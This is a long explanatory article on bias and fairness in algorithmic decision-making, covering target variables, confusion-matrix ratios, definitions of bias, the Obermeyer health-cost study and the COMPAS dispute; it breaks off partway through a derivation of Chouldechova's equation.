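# Bias, fairness and trustworthiness in algorithmic decision-making: what the words mean, how they are measured and where people disagree

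## How an algorithm decides about people, with one worked example

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer programs to make decisions about people, or to help officials and managers make them. Courts consult such programs when they decide whom to release before trial. Employers use them to sort job applications, banks to approve loans, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and public agencies to select benefit claims or reports of child neglect for closer review. People argue about whether these programs are biased, whether they are fair and whether they deserve trust. Much of that argument depends on a few simple ratios and is hard to follow without knowing where they come from.

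Not all of these programs learn from data. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways a college could automate admissions. The college could write a rule by hand, such as admitting everyone who scores above a set mark and has at least one extracurricular activity, and have software apply it. It could train a model on its admissions officers' past choices, so that the software imitates their judgement. Or it could train a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit the applicants with the highest predictions. Handwritten rules remain common in welfare. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) describes an example from Germany, where eligibility for a care allowance depends on a form that uses a four-point scale to rate a person's independence in activities such as washing and moving about.

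Most of the dispute about fairness concerns prediction. Wang and colleagues searched news reports, research papers and data-science contests, found 47 possible real-world examples, and studied eight of them closely. Their cases include COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend; HireVue's assessments of job candidates; the lender Upstart's credit model; and a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

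### From past records to a decision

Developers begin by choosing a target variable, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. A lender might choose loan default. The COMPAS target is "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", according to documentation quoted in *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019). Employers have used sales representatives' number of sales, whether flight attendants stay a year, and tutors' average client ratings. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the choice often depends on which data already exist.

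Earlier decisions also affect the records. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned to rate patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. Those patients were more likely to go to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. The model predicted the recorded outcome correctly, but a doctor wants to know how a patient would do without special treatment. Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that this kind of mismatch is pervasive in medicine, because decision-makers usually care about what would happen under a choice they have not yet made.

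Let X stand for what an agency knows about a child, Y for the recorded outcome, and Y(0) for the outcome the child would have had without intervention. An agency deciding whether to investigate a report needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention. A model trained on all past cases estimates E[Y | X], which mixes children who got help with children who did not. One fix is to train only on cases the agency did not pursue. This works if, among children with the same recorded features, the agency's past decision was unrelated to how they would have fared without intervention, and if there were some cases of every kind that the agency did not pursue.

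Analysts now use language models for some of this work. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the code for such predictors. With no hint in the prompt, none of the six older models dealt with the problem in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. The five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. Another 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in the text but failed to fix it in the code. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the success rate rose to 99–100%. The models can therefore write the correct code, but someone usually has to identify the problem for them first.

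Once developers have chosen a target, they train the model by giving a learning algorithm many past examples, each pairing a person's features with the recorded outcome. The algorithm looks for a formula that links the two, which is then used to score each new person. Ideally, the score is the share of people with exactly those features who have the outcome, written P(Y = 1 | X = x). Real data never cover every combination of features, so real scores are approximations. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, call predicting a particular person's future from such patterns a "leap of faith", and note that insurers and lenders made such predictions long before machine learning.

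A score is not yet a decision. Someone has to set a threshold, the value above which the person counts as positive. If mistakes have known costs, the best threshold follows from them. Suppose an applicant has a probability p of being qualified. Selecting that applicant has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of taking on an unqualified person. Rejecting the applicant has an expected cost of p times the cost of losing a qualified one. Selection is therefore the cheaper choice when

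p > (cost of a false positive) / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

If a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a false positive is three times as bad, the threshold rises to three quarters. In practice, convention or capacity often determines the threshold. American lenders commonly require a FICO credit score of 620, on a scale from 300 to 850, for their better rates. The Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning* (de Raaij, 2026) give the corresponding default rate as 18%. An agency with a fixed number of caseworkers may set the threshold to select only as many cases as they can handle, and *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) builds this constraint into its method.

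Then a person or the software acts on the result. Upstart has said that 73% of its loans are fully automated. In Amsterdam, staff used a tool called Smart Check to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness* lists it as out of use since September 2023. Britain's welfare department told Parliament in October 2026, in a written answer headed *Social Security Benefits*, that it does not use machine-learning models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That wording does not rule out models that flag a claim to an official, who then refers it.

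Specialists describe the person's role as in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (watching and stepping in when something looks wrong) or over the loop (setting aims and reviewing overall results). How much the person adds has to be tested. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files, some with a risk score and some without. The score did not make the participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions, where reviewers' decisions did not systematically depend on which of two model scores they saw. This slightly eases the worry that an arbitrary choice between models decides whether an applicant is admitted, but, as the paper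 warns, it is not evidence that the reviewers were catching the models' mistakes.

### The worked example

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 50 people are qualified, compared with 20 in group B. An algorithm scores everyone and selects those whose scores meet a threshold. Statisticians call a table of the results a confusion matrix.

| Group A | Selected | Not selected | Total |
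|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Unqualified | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

| Group B | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Unqualified | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Five ratios summarize each table.

| Measure | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ everyone | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
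| Selection rate | selected ÷ everyone | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| False negative rate | qualified and not selected ÷ all qualified | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |

Applicants face the same error rates in both groups. An unqualified person has a one-in-five chance of being selected, and a qualified person has a one-in-five chance of being rejected. But for the employer, the same 200 decisions mean that four in five of the people selected from group A can do the job, compared with only half of those selected from group B. The share is lower in group B because 80 of its applicants are unqualified. The algorithm selects a fifth of them, or 16, which is also the number of qualified people it selects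 from that group.

The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who lack the outcome, here the unqualified applicants. In symbols it is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), where Ŷ = 1 means that the algorithm classed the person as positive and Y = 0 means that the person lacks the outcome. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives this standard definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly divides by the number of people whom the algorithm classed as positive. That formula would give group A a rate of 10/50, or 20%, and group B a rate of 16/32, or 50%, although their false positive rates are equal. A reader who relied on it would misjudge what equal false positive rates require. The mistake is easy to make in a field whose terminology Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) call "wildly inconsistent" in *Prediction-Based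 Decisions and Fairness*.

A "positive" classification can help or harm the person classified. In hiring and lending, it brings the job or the loan, so the people with a grievance are the false negatives, who were wrongly rejected. With a pretrial risk score, a positive is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive may be jailed over a crime he or she would not have committed.

The example also assumes we know which rejected applicants were qualified, which real decision-makers rarely do. Upstart sees defaults only among people who got a loan. When a lender or a judge uses a score, the predicted event has not happened yet, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a human reviewer has no better access to it than the model does. An employer could calculate selection rates from its hiring records alone and, after a year or so, positive predictive values. To calculate the base rates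 and both error rates, it would need some evidence about the applicants it rejected.

### What the numbers stand for

Deciding who is "qualified" also involves choosing what to measure, because nobody can observe directly whether someone is a good employee. Jacobs and Wallach, borrowing from the social sciences, call such a quality a construct and the measurable quantity that stands in for it an operationalization. Income, for instance, can serve as an operationalization of socioeconomic status, but a wealthy artist with low earnings would then rank near the bottom. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives a hiring example in which a firm measures employee quality by average salary over the past three years and so builds existing pay gaps between men and women into its assessment of quality.

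Mistakes at this stage carry over into the ratios. Suppose that 8 of the 16 people in group B counted as selected but unqualified were in fact good workers whose supervisors had underrated them. Correcting the error leaves the algorithm's selections unchanged, but group B's base rate rises to 28%, its false positive rate falls from 20% to 11% (8/72), and its positive predictive value rises from 50% to 75% (24/32).

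Jacobs and Wallach propose testing an operationalization for reliability and validity before anyone relies on it. A reliable measure gives similar results for similar inputs. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Validity is whether the measure captures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, ranging from whether the numbers look plausible to what happens when people use them, and treat it as a matter of degree.

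A strong example comes from American healthcare. Hospitals used models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, but many of these models predicted patients' future costs instead of their future needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Less had been spent on Black patients with comparable needs, so the model ranked them too low, and they made up only 18% of the patients it selected. Checking how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed this. Barocas and colleagues argue that if the health system's real aim was to save money, then cost was the right target for that aim, and the objection should be to the aim itself.

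Jacobs and Wallach then apply the same analysis to fairness, which is also a construct. People infer it from measures such as the five above because they can't read it directly off a confusion matrix. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, puts the number of proposed definitions at over 20. Fairness is also a contested concept, an idea associated with the philosopher W. B. Gallie, which means that people who use it agree that it matters but persistently dispute what it requires.

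Two people can therefore disagree about a fairness measure because they measure the same idea of fairness differently, or because they have different ideas of fairness. If both think that fairness means sharing the burden of mistakes equally, they may still argue over whether false positives, false negatives or some combination best captures that burden. This is a dispute about measurement. A third person may think that selection should mean the same thing whichever group the applicant comes from. That person will judge the algorithm by the 80% and the 50% in the last row of the table and consider the matching error rates irrelevant. Jacobs and Wallach class this as a dispute about values, and they class the quarrel over COMPAS the same way. They complain that computer scientists often conduct such disputes as if they were about mathematics, which makes them harder to follow for the people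 whom the systems affect most.

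## What "bias" means

Arguments about bias run into the same difficulty, because statisticians, lawyers and computer scientists use the word for different things. To a statistician, a method of estimation is biased if its errors lean in one direction. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, then

bias = E[θ̂] − θ,

where E[θ̂] is the average estimate the method would give over many samples. Suppose a method puts the share of qualified applicants in group B of the worked example at 25% on average. The true share is 20%, so the bias is 5 percentage points. A method whose estimates scatter widely but average out at 20% has no bias, though any single estimate may be badly wrong.

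In everyday speech and in law, calling a decision biased is an accusation. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum equated this kind of bias with unfair discrimination. They wrote that a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people an opportunity or a good, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". A landlord who rejects tenants because of their religion is biased in this sense even if he hasn't estimated anything. Lawmakers decide which grounds count, and some recent government rules add political bias to the list of race, sex and religion.

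Machine-learning researchers also use "bias" in a neutral sense. Many different formulas fit any finite set of past cases, so a learning algorithm has to prefer some to others. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias, and a common one favours simple formulas. Suppose that applicants with two years' experience did badly in a job and those with six years' did well. Some formulas that fit these cases predict that someone with four years' experience will do well, and others predict that they will do badly. An algorithm with no preference among these formulas could not make a prediction.

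*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines bias almost as neutrally, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". Treatment includes perception, representation and prediction as well as decisions. By this definition any useful classifier is biased, since one that treated everyone alike would give everyone the same answer. The hiring algorithm in the worked example selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, so it is biased in favour of the qualified. A model that overstated every applicant's chances by ten percentage points would not be biased in this sense, because it would treat them all alike. ISO/IEC define statistical bias separately to cover such errors.

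They call harmful bias "unwanted bias" and use "fair" and "unfair" only for a system's results. For example, a university that mostly hires people with relevant qualifications is biased but can be fair. A university that rejects every candidate is unbiased, but the qualified candidates would consider it unfair.

### Biased by which standard?

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) cover most of these uses by defining bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal, social or psychological. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists in the American figures they cite, so both professions deviate from the general population. Whether either figure also reveals a moral bias depends on what the share ought to be and how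 it came about. The history of workplace discrimination against women gives more reason to suspect moral bias in the engineering figure.

People can easily misunderstand each other about the hiring example because they apply different standards. Someone who expects equal selection rates will call the algorithm biased against group B. Someone who expects equal error rates will find no bias. An employer who expects selected candidates to be equally likely to be qualified will see a bias in favour of group B. All three describe the same 200 decisions correctly. This is why Danks and London call a bare accusation of bias "uninformative". To make it informative, the accuser has to name the standard, the source and size of the deviation, and the reason for objecting to it.

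Sometimes no system can meet every standard. If sex carries statistical information about an outcome, using it may break a moral or legal norm, but ignoring it will make a model's predictions deviate from the statistics. They argue that it is then unclear what "unbiased" means. They leave open whether a model may use sex purely as a stand-in for a legitimate trait that is hard to measure.

It also follows that a statistical bias can be harmless. ISO/IEC give the example of a self-driving car that systematically mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants. This makes no difference as long as the car is equally keen to avoid both. Statisticians often introduce a bias on purpose, because

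mean squared error = bias² + variance,

and accepting a little bias can reduce the variance a lot. Suppose a small clinic readmits 30% of its patients in the long run, but an analyst has records for only ten of them. The share readmitted among those ten is an unbiased estimate, and it will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. If the analyst instead takes the midpoint between that share and a national rate of 20%, the estimate is biased, since it averages 25%. But it varies only half as much, and the typical error falls to about 9 points.

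A statistical bias can correct a moral one. Danks and London imagine developers training a model that will allocate health care. The model's decisions will affect who is healthy in future, so training it on existing records could help preserve an unjust distribution of health. The developers might instead train it on data that reflect the distribution they think is right. The model would then deviate from the facts to meet the moral standard.

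Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, object to using "bias" as a neutral umbrella term for any deviation from any standard. When members of the public call for an end to algorithmic bias, they usually mean an end to racism, sexism and similar prejudices. Under the neutral definition, nobody can ever eliminate bias, so opponents of change can dismiss the demand as though people were "calling for round squares". Edenberg and Wood still accept the distinctions, because they see great value in specifying what went wrong and for whom. They also concede that switching to the word "justice" could start an equally long debate about what justice requires. Their worry applies mainly to vague complaints, since a specific complaint, such as that equally sick patients get unequal help, can't be dismissed on the grounds that every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias.

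### Where bias comes from

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted morally important biases into three categories by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who design a system, and usually predates the system. Technical bias comes from the tools and the design, as when a screen is too small to show every option or a programmer forces a vague concept into a formula. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for example when designers rely on written instructions and the users turn out to be unable to read.

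Real cases do not always fit one category. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, discusses Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them so that a city could decide which roads to repair. Wealthier neighbourhoods have more smartphones, so they sent more reports. One could call this bias preexisting because wealth was already unequal, technical because the app needed a certain kind of phone, or emergent because the designers had misjudged who would use it. Stinson suggests asking separately where in the system a bias arises and who, if anyone, is to blame for it.

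Many computer scientists say, more simply, that bias comes from data. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote in 2020 that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased". Stinson offers a counterexample from the same year. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then took longer than expected to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. In US census data, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people, so alphabetical order can act as a proxy for race. The boards' list of names was accurate, so the bias came from assigning pupils alphabetically rather than from errors in the data.

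Data are still a common source of bias, and they can cause it in several ways. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) illustrate these ways with the example of a university that uses past records to predict which students will succeed.

A university building an admissions model must choose a target variable, the outcome the model predicts. If it chooses first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties that year, the model will rate them lower than if it had chosen second-year grades. If it chooses staff members' informal assessments, and those staff are prejudiced, the model will learn to reproduce their prejudice, even where two groups of students perform equally well.

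An unrepresentative sample causes a different problem. If the university surveys students' needs only at the counselling service, it will learn little about students who never go there, and its predictions for them will be worse. Stinson cites a larger example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 finding that face-analysis software was far less accurate at classifying the gender of Black women than of white men. The usual explanation is that developers had trained the software on too few Black and female faces.

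A model can reproduce an injustice even if its training records are complete and accurate. If racism at a university lowers minority students' grades, the records will correctly show those lower grades, and a model trained on them will predict lower grades for minority students in the next intake.

The university also has results only for the students it admitted, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose admissions officers accepted applicants from an unfamiliar school only after an outstanding, unrecorded interview, and those students did well. A model trained on their grades would overrate later applicants from that school. If the officers had instead relaxed their standards for that school, the model would underrate its strong applicants.

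A model that worked well in one setting can become biased when it is moved to another. Danks and London give the example of a system that moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic and recommends care as if the clinic had the same resources. Changing what a model is used for can matter as much as changing where it is used. If a model underrates minority students, a university will wrongly reject some of them if it uses the model for admissions, but will give them more help if it uses the model to allocate extra support.

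### The health-care cost study

The hospital model that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs is a well-documented case of a poorly chosen target. Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial model works, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the model's inputs, its scores, the outcome its makers trained it to predict, and the patients' later medical records.

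They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the model scored every patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

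Obermeyer and colleagues then compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If R is the score and Y is an outcome, the model is unbiased by their test when

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

The result depended on which outcome they used for Y.

| Outcome, for patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
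| Yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

They wrote that, judged by costs, "one could call the algorithm unbiased", but it was heavily biased when judged by health. Black patients also had worse diabetes, kidney failure, anaemia and high blood pressure than white patients with the same score. Both results held because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover could not explain the gap. The study suggests other causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicted these costs accurately would understate how sick Black patients were, whatever the cause of the gap.

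To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure comes from a simulation that used the illnesses patients actually had in the year the model was meant to predict. No model could know these in advance, so the figure doesn't show what a repaired algorithm would do. A second experiment gives a better idea of what a new target could achieve. The researchers trained three models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and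 nearly double the first share, 26.7%, when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at predicting costs. The patients it picked accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for those picked by the total-cost model.

Doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. It would have been 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

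The researchers shared their results with the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Together they tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost and left the rest of the method unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is good evidence that changing the target can remove most of such a gap in the scores, but it does not show that patients received better care.

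### Accurate data from an unjust world

The hospital could have used a better target. The case is harder when the target is right, the records are accurate and the predictions come true. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a minority applicant will get low grades if admitted to the university where racism lowers minority students' grades. People disagree about whether this model is biased.

Those who say the model is not biased can point out that its prediction has no systematic error. The university is racist, and raising the predicted grade would hide that. A student-support office needs the accurate prediction to know who will need help. Fazelpour and Danks mention recent attempts to use gaps in a model's predictions to find unnoticed discrimination. People who take this view can still condemn a university that rejects the applicant. They blame the decision and regard the model as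 a tool that was misused.

Fazelpour and Danks reject the comparison with a hammer because developers choose what a model should be good at, so the model reflects their judgement of what matters. They also stress that the low prediction does not reflect anything intrinsic to the student. If the university uses it to turn her away, she is disadvantaged by how the university treated earlier students. On this view, the model is biased when judged by a moral standard, however accurate it is.

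Much of this dispute is about what the model should predict. Let Y be the grade the applicant would get at the university as it is, and Y* the grade she would get there without the racism. The model estimates E[Y | X] correctly, but its prediction is too low as an estimate of E[Y* | X]. Someone who thinks admissions should depend on Y* can therefore call the model biased in the statistician's sense too. Tal similarly argues that medical models often predict the wrong quantity. But nobody has observed the university without racism, so any estimate of Y* rests on assumptions.

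The argument for using Y* is strong here because the university is responsible for the gap and could close it. It is weaker for a lender whose applicants earn less because of discrimination elsewhere. The lender cannot restore the lost income, and applicants may end up worse off with a loan they cannot repay. Some people also argue that no one may impose an egalitarian standard of bias on those who reject it.

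Arrest records can involve both problems. Edenberg and Wood point out that Black men in the United States are more likely than white men to live in heavily policed neighbourhoods and to face racial profiling, so police re-arrest them more often. If part of the difference in arrests reflects policing rather than crime, arrest is a poor target, as cost was for the hospital. If past injustice has also affected who commits crimes, even a perfect record of offences would leave the hard case unresolved.

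### Whether researchers define the word

A reader can judge a claim of bias only if its author names a standard, and many researchers do not. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett et al. (2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology. They found that the papers' motivations were often vague or inconsistent and lacked an account of why the behaviour in question is wrong. The techniques for measuring or reducing bias also matched those motivations poorly. Blodgett et al. asked researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

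Later reviews give little sign of general improvement. *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) found that only two of the 15 papers it covered defined bias and related terms. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) includes a survey of 304 papers and criticizes the field's very limited definitions of gender bias. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, also reports narrow conceptions of bias that centre on gender. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that "algorithmic bias" can mean either a bias that shows up in a model or one that the model creates.

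The most encouraging figures come from *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), a review of research on cultural bias. It found that 75% of papers gave a concrete definition, but only 45% gave clear normative reasons for their choices. In the rest, readers had to work out why the measured differences were wrong. These reviews cover different fields and count different things, so they cannot establish a trend.

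## Group fairness measures and why they conflict

When researchers do name a standard, they often pick one of the ratios in the confusion matrix and require it to be the same in every protected group. Anyone who knows people's groups, the algorithm's predictions and the true outcomes can check such a measure without looking inside the model. Most of the debate is about four group measures. In the definitions below, G is a person's group, R the score, Ŷ the classification and Y the outcome.

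### Four measures and the complaints they answer

Equal selection rates means that the algorithm classes the same share of each group as positive:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

Statistical parity requires an algorithm to select the same share of each group, which addresses the complaint that a group gets too few of the jobs or loans. The hiring algorithm in the worked example fails this test because it selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B. A looser version requires only that the lower rate be at least 80% of the higher one. The algorithm fails that too, since 32/50 is 64%. An auditor can check selection rates without knowing who was qualified. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as one reason many legal and professional frameworks use them.

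For the same reason, the measure doesn't distinguish good selection from bad. *Classification* describes a company that chooses carefully among group A's applicants and carelessly among group B's, while hiring the same share of each. More of its hires from group B will then do badly, giving the group a poor track record. Another version of the measure compares selection rates only among people who share some feature, such as education. An employer who wants to keep a group out can get around this version by demanding more education than the job needs.

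Equal error rates consists of two conditions, one for each kind of mistake:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = b).

Under this measure, people whom the algorithm classified wrongly, such as a qualified applicant who missed out on a job or a harmless defendant with a high risk score, can object if such mistakes happen more often in their group. The hiring algorithm satisfies this measure. Some people ask only for equal false negative rates in hiring, because a false negative there means a qualified person misses out on a job.

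Predictive parity compares the people whom the algorithm classed as positive:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b).

This matters most to whoever acts on the classification. The hiring algorithm fails, at 80% for group A and 50% for group B.

Calibration within groups concerns the score. For every score s and every group g,

P(Y = 1 | R = s, G = g) = s.

Calibration within groups addresses the complaint that the same score means different things for different people. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of success for men and a 50% chance for women, anyone who knew this would have a reason to treat men and women with that score differently.

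Calibration within groups and predictive parity sound alike, but a score can have one without the other. Suppose the hiring algorithm uses only two scores in each group. In group A, 50 people score 0.8 and 50 score 0.2. In group B, 32 people score 0.5 and 68 score about 0.06. The scores are accurate, so 40 of the 50 people who score 0.8 are qualified, 16 of the 32 who score 0.5 are, and so on. If the algorithm selects everyone who scores at least 0.5, the confusion matrices are the same as in the worked example. The scores are calibrated within both groups, but predictive parity fails because the people selected in group A have higher scores than those selected in group B.

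Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses "calibration" for a weaker condition, that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups, even if that frequency differs from the score. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so they can meet this condition but cannot be calibrated in the strict sense. *Classification* calls the condition sufficiency and proves that scores that meet it can be calibrated within groups by relabeling them. If 60% of people with a score of 8 reoffend in each group, relabeling the 8 as 0.6 makes that score calibrated.

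Ordinary training often produces sufficiency, provided people's groups can be predicted from the data. *Classification* reports that a standard model trained to predict income from census records in California, Texas and Florida was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. A rule requiring sufficiency would therefore change little of what developers already do.

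### The COMPAS dispute

These measures became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS. The tool does not use race as an input, but in May 2016 the American news organization ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes the analysis. Through a public-records request, ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. It kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to decide on pretrial release, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 matches, 3.75% were wrong.

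They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The journalists combined medium and high into one "higher risk" category because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

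| Outcome and rating | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 44.9% of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28.0% of Black defendants low risk, compared with 47.7% of white defendants. Its mistakes therefore tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white defendants. Larson and colleagues also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records and the same later outcome.

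Raising the bar for "higher risk", which some critics thought the journalists had set too low, does not remove the gap in false positive rates. When Larson and colleagues counted only high scores, the rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Chouldechova doubts that a high bar suits the purpose, citing estimates that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and 15 or more times as bad as flagging a harmless person. By the threshold formula, a ratio of 2.6 would mean flagging anyone with a risk above 28%.

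Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. It defends COMPAS with predictive values, which come from the same table. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. By this measure, a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, and if anything slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. Northpointe also objected that the journalists had not reported overall accuracy by race, which was similar, at 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. Three criminal-justice specialists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, argued that the proper test was whether Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate, and found that they did.

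All these figures came from a flawed dataset. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the journalists had kept people in the two-year sample if they had either reoffended or been observed for two years. The records ended too early for anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 to have been observed for that long. The journalists correctly dropped such people if they had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. Without those 998 people, the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Northpointe and Flores's team had used the same data and also missed the mistake.

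| Measure | Black, original | White, original | Black, corrected | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 27.9% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of those people. The false negative rates barely change because the 998 extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds after the correction. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker, since both predictive values fall and the gap between them widens from about four points to about six.

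### Why both sides had their figures right

ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same counts by different totals. ProPublica grouped defendants by what they went on to do and checked how COMPAS had rated them, while Northpointe grouped them by rating and checked what they went on to do. Chouldechova derived an equation that relates the two sets of rates.

Take a group of n people with base rate p. The number who have the outcome is pn, and the algorithm correctly flags (1 − FNR)pn of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. These true positives make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, where PPV is the positive predictive value. The false positives make up the remaining share, 1 − PPV, so

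false positives = (1 − FNR)pn × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who lack the outcome gives the false positive rate:

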